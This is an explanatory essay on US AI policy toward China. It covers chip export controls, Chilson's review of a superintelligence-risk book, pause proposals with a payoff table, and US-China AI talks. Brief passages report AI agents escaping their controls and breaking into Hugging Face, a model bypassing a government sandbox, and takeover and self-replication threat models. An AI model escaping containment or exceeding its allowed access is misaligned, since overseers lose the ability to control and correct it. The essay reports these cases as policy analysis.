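US policy on selling chips to China has changed repeatedly. In 2025, the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed to comply with earlier controls. That December it loosened the rules for the H200, and the Commerce Department began approving sales case by case, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Some analysts fear that Nvidia will make chips for China with factory capacity it could have used for American customers. If so, the sales would also reduce the supplies that Chilson told Hageman are needed by American companies.

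David Feith, a former US national security official, argued for export controls before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Feith (2026) said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He also cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the US in 2026. He attributed much of this gap to export controls. More compute lets a developer train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so a country short of chips falls behind in all three.

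ITIF responds that controls isolate American companies from the world market and make room for Chinese competitors. An article that Brookings published after the H200 decision argues that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is close, and that otherwise they shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The article's evidence was that AI progress had plateaued, but models improved quickly in 2026. Strict controls still cost American suppliers sales, however fast AI develops.

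In ICLE's account, a person's view of export controls depends a lot on how soon they expect powerful AI and how quickly they think Huawei can improve. If the most important advances come soon, a country without chips may be unable to run advanced AI on a large scale, even if it copies the models. If they take ten years or more, China will probably have learned to make its own chips, and the controls will mostly have cost Nvidia money and sped up China's effort.

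Both sides have cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an excellent model despite the controls. That looks like a failure of the controls, but the Institute for Progress, which worries about loopholes, points out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia H800 and H20 chips that the US had allowed Chinese firms to buy. The H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence about what a Chinese lab could do without American chips, and better evidence that the controls came late.

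Feith's figures indicate that China is short of advanced chips, but Egan's figure of 400 gigawatts suggests that it isn't short of energy. The United States is in nearly the opposite position, so Chilson's energy proposals and Feith's chip controls don't conflict.

China makes few good chips, yet its best open-weight model got within about three months of the American frontier. DeepSeek's legal purchases may help explain this. Remote access may also have helped, since a Chinese lab can rent Nvidia chips in a data center abroad without importing any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described growing interest in Congress in restricting such access as of January 2026, just as new licensing reopened a path for H200 sales to China. It said the two developments together sent mixed signals about what the US was trying to accomplish.

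Export controls can slow China's AI development without stopping it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that restrictions on hardware alone won't prevent China from developing advanced AI. It is also unclear whether Washington will maintain the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with Beijing over technology and enforcing the controls firmly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between.

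### Free at home, restricted at the border

Someone who puts competition with China first can oppose domestic AI regulation and still support export controls, because light regulation is meant to speed up American developers and chip controls are meant to slow down Chinese ones. The AI Action Plan tries to do both. On the podcast, Chilson welcomed its effort to cut red tape, and Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed its tighter export controls. *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes a version of this approach in which American compute is exported widely, "just not to China," which would also meet Chilson's complaint about allies.

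The reasons behind the two policies are harder to reconcile. Chilson opposes rules on models because they burden every harmless use of a general-purpose tool. Chips have even more general uses, and an export ban stops Chinese hospitals as well as the Chinese army from buying them. And if a frontier model is dangerous enough in Chinese hands to justify the ban, its capabilities matter before anyone uses it to cause harm.

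A defender of both policies could reply that export controls depend on who the buyer is. Washington has specific reasons to distrust the Chinese government and no comparable reason to distrust every developer in California. The distinction is fair, but anyone who draws it concedes that the government may sometimes restrict a general-purpose technology without waiting for a harmful use.

An American company that rents its overseas data center to a Chinese lab is using its own chips. On a plain reading of Chilson and Smith's wording of the right to compute, a federal limit on remote access would restrict that use, so the government would have to show that the limit was demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored. National security would count as a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring would be harder to prove if the limit treated a lab that trains frontier models the same as a company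 that makes a translation app. In their comment, Chilson and Smith don't say whether the right would extend to data centers overseas.

A strict free trader could also consistently oppose both kinds of restriction, but would then be putting free trade ahead of competition with China. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, say that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits. That criticism doesn't fit Chilson, who isn't known to have defended any such loophole. But if the American lead matters most, the policies that affect it most should get the most attention. Feith at least gives figures for China's shortage of chips, while Chilson gives none for what state AI laws cost American developers. Chilson has spent years on state laws, but his known remarks on chip exports take up only a few minutes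 of a podcast.

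## Whether competition with China answers calls to slow down

The US government uses chip controls to slow Chinese developers. Many people who worry about AI safety want American developers to slow down too, and some want the whole world to stop. Opponents usually reply that China would keep going. Chilson did not make that argument when he responded to the most drastic of these proposals.

### What the safety advocates ask for

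The best-known case for stopping is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone uses anything like today's methods to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this sentence.

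They reason that humans succeed because of how well we predict and steer the world. Machines will become better at both, since they are faster, can copy themselves and can modify their own design. Developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, so they can't fully specify what a system will pursue. They argue that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours would pursue those goals relentlessly and remove anyone who interfered.

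Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt because they think a superintelligence would kill Americans and Chinese people alike, whichever country built it first. As Chilson summarizes their proposals, governments would monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight state-of-the-art AI chips without oversight, and make AI research a crime. An international coalition would destroy rogue data centers, with airstrikes if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war.

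Others ask for less. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. By September, more researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were joining calls for a slowdown, according to headlines read out in Hendrix (2026), *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. Anthropic's chief executive also called for a slower pace, and the company wants independent monitors inside AI developers.

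That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

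Because an act of Congress can't stop a lab in Hangzhou, the bill on its own would create a unilateral pause, in which one country stops or slows frontier development whatever others do. Yudkowsky and Soares want something closer to a coordinated pause, in which several countries, including the United States and China, slow down together under terms each can check. Competition with China is a much better objection to a unilateral pause than to a coordinated one.

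### Chilson's answer to the case for a halt

Chilson's fullest known reply to the safety advocates is *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the February/March 2026 issue of Reason. He never mentions China, and he spends most of the review arguing that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong about the danger. He also calls the proposed halt "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" because militarized international bodies would have to enforce a ban on a technology that already improves health and productivity.

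His main complaint is that their definition of intelligence assumes what they needed to prove. Including the ability to steer the world as well as predict it would make any very intelligent system dangerous by definition. Chilson points out that systems often have one ability without the other. Google Maps, for example, can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic. He says large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, also predict without steering. Companies build agents on top of them, but he says the parts that set goals and make plans rely on "traditional, interpretable techniques" that engineers design.

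He is right that a definition can't establish a danger. But the book's argument depends only on somebody building systems that do both, and companies are trying hard to do so because such systems are useful. His description of agents was doubtful when he wrote it. In most agents, the language model's output determines the next step, and the engineers' code mainly carries out that step and returns the results. Developers also reward models during training for completing long tasks, which in effect trains them to steer.

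Two incidents since the review are hard to reconcile with Chilson's picture of planning components that engineers can read and control. One is the Hugging Face break-in. For the other, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox (a closed testing environment) run by Britain's AI Security Institute. In both incidents, agents got past controls meant to contain them, though neither shows an AI trying to wipe out humanity.

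His argument about complex systems is better. Markets predict and steer, nobody fully understands or controls them, and they have made people richer. A superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to whatever it does, and no predictor, however clever, has an accurate shortcut for predicting some of these. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could plan humanity's end in detail and have everything go right, but a weaker reason to think people would be safe. Humans drove many species to extinction without understanding ecology. Markets also depend on human buyers and sellers, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that could do without people.

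Chilson also says that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers thought experiments instead. Some more sympathetic readers have similar complaints. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* agrees with about half of what the authors say, but finds that they prove a fair bit less than they state and barely argue for two premises they rely on. These are good grounds for rejecting the book's certainty. But even a one-in-twenty chance of extinction would justify a lot of caution, so to reject a slowdown as well, Chilson would have to show that the danger is small. He shows only that the authors haven't proved it to be near certain.

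Chilson could have made the same arguments in his review if China had no AI industry. In a comment to the White House, he and Smith wrote that China is poised to take the lead if the US stumbles or slows. That is the closest he is known to have come to using China as an argument against a slowdown, but they were objecting to state laws and red tape, not to a pause. He wrote the review months before the September warnings and the Sanders-Casar bill, so it is not a reply to either, and his views on them may differ from those in the review. At the end of the review, he lists cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption as real risks that he wants governments to address.

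Chilson had already proposed changes to the AI Safety Institute, the main federal body working on AI safety. The Biden administration had created it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and develop ways to measure their risks. In their March 2025 comment, Chilson and Smith asked the Trump administration to rename it the AI Standards Institute, depoliticize it and return it to NIST's general structure. They argued that standard-setting bodies suffer when they can make controversial policy decisions "better suited to elected officials." That June, the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

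They made this proposal without citing China as a reason, and they didn't object to testing models. Their principle is even compatible with a pause, as long as elected officials decide on it. Someone would still have to define which models a pause covers and check what those models can do, and a trusted standards body would be a natural choice.

### What the China argument has to assume

Other people do use China as a reason not to slow down. President Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When used against a unilateral pause, this argument requires only that China would continue, which is very plausible. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, writes that China plans to advance in all areas of AI despite its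 security worries. The country's "AI Plus" strategy aims to spread the technology through industry, government, research and daily life.

The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the American frontier, so a year's pause would probably give up the lead, but a pause of a few weeks probably wouldn't. American officials also accuse China of stealing AI technology, which China denies. If the accusation is true, a pause would also slow Chinese labs somewhat, because they would have less to copy. Still, anyone who wants a long unilateral pause has a serious problem, including Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own reasoning implies that a Chinese superintelligence would kill everyone in the countries that had paused.

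A coordinated pause is harder to dismiss, because the argument from competition then works only if China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat undetected. Whether China would do either depends partly on what each side expects to gain. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers, where higher is better. The first number in each pair is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets.

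| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People who say that China will race regardless usually have something like the prisoner's dilemma from game theory in mind. Suppose that if China slows, the US gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and that if China races, the US gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The US does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed. Neither country can rely on the other's promise to slow down, because each gains by breaking its own.

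Now suppose that a country that rushes ahead alone may lose control of what it builds, and that this risk cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. If China slows, the US now does better by slowing too, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If China races, the US still does better by racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable as long as the two countries trust each other, but if they don't, mutual racing is stable.

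In the same example, if China slows with probability *p*, the US gets 3*p* on average by slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, by racing. Slowing is the better choice if the US trusts China enough to put *p* above one half. Inspections would help mainly by making each side think the other is more likely to slow.

But both governments have to believe in the danger. If only the US does, China still expects 4 from racing alone and will race whatever the US does, so the US will race too. The result is the same if only China believes in it. Chilson's review therefore matters more to the case against a coordinated pause than his remarks about China do. If he is right that the danger is negligible, the first version applies and the China argument is strong. If he is wrong, the argument's strength depends on how large the danger is and whether Beijing sees it.

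The example leaves out that governments can slow down a little or a lot, that companies have their own interests, and that an accident in one country could harm the other. The last omission matters most when the danger is an AI that nobody controls. In that case, the argument from competition with China works only if the danger is small, or at least smaller when the US leads.

The second possibility has some merit, because a country that is ahead can stop to test its models and still be ahead afterwards. But this helps only if the country gives up some of its lead to do the testing, which people who cite competition with China usually discourage. The summer's incidents involved one American developer and one Chinese one, too few to show which country's models are safer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in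 cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His point is reasonable for hostile use, but it doesn't apply to an American model that escapes its own developer.

Some forms of cheating would be easier to detect than others. If training a top model takes several gigawatts, as Anthropic expects, a secret attempt would need a data center that is very hard to hide. But DeepSeek showed that developers can learn to get more capability from less computing power, so the limits would have to tighten over time. This may be why Yudkowsky and Soares set theirs as low as eight chips. Enforcing a limit that low would be far more intrusive.

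Chinese standards already let developers hire outsiders to assess safety, and they envisage outside bodies auditing open models. But The Straits Times notes that China has not proposed the kind of monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic wants. Letting in American inspectors would be a much bigger step.

### Would China agree?

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI for longer than many Americans realize. A safety framework released under the guidance of China's cyberspace regulator in September 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence, and adopted "preventing loss of control" as a principle. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a newer framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. Guidelines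 from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior.

State security minister Chen Yixin's article of September 13, 2026, gets more attention but is weaker evidence. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Chen named six main risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. In a Ukrainian account, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*, Сизов (2026) reports that Beijing worried most that "hostile forces" would use AI for propaganda and "cognitive warfare." Chen also named American models as threats to Chinese infrastructure. A government that fears American AI may want to limit it by agreement, but it also has a reason to build its own.

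Chen's fears differ from those of Yudkowsky and Soares, as do those of most Chinese policymakers, who largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the example's terms, they may still expect something close to 4 from racing alone. Hengesbaugh may be right that runaway AI would not serve China's interests, but Beijing would accept limits for that reason only if it agreed with him.

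Beijing has so far been hostile to slowing down. Thorbecke writes that it dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. The state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War" tactic. The suspicion is understandable, since a pause that froze both countries where they stand would preserve the American lead, and the appeal came from an American company while Washington was restricting China's access to chips. Beijing might respond differently to an offer that included something it wants, such as that access, but the US would then be giving up one of its main advantages in exchange for the pause.

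A more cynical view of China's talk about safety is that China supports global governance because it would gain influence over the rules and constrain the leader in AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing courting the rest of the world with open-source AI even as it held its first AI dialogue with Washington. Kynge's account of a government that wants to write the world's rules while its companies catch up fits this view. So does the part of Chen's article where he complains that leading countries could use national security to justify controls on technology and "monopolize" standards.

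That is probably at least partly true, but it doesn't rule out an agreement. Governments rarely sign treaties they expect to lose from. The cynical view is a good reason to look closely at what China proposes and to insist on inspections. It also suggests that Beijing will prefer agreements on standards to limits on training.

The talks between Trump and President Xi Jinping are the most direct evidence. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's (2026) *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. When they met in Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what Trump calls "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, but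 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for either side to use the channel.

Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). At the summit on November 19, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

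The next day, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him saying that this has "nothing to do with competition." Neither country gives up much by keeping a person in charge of military operations, so the agreement doesn't show that they could also agree to limit AI training. But Bessent plainly doesn't think that a race with China rules out agreements with it.

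None of these agreements slows down any training run. They do give each government a way to tell the other when something goes wrong, which is one of the easier ways to build trust. They don't show that China would refuse a coordinated pause, because Beijing's rejection in September was of an appeal from American companies and researchers, and Trump, who opposes global rules, is unlikely to have offered it a mutual pause. Xi has asked for coordination and human control, which falls well short of offering to stop. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
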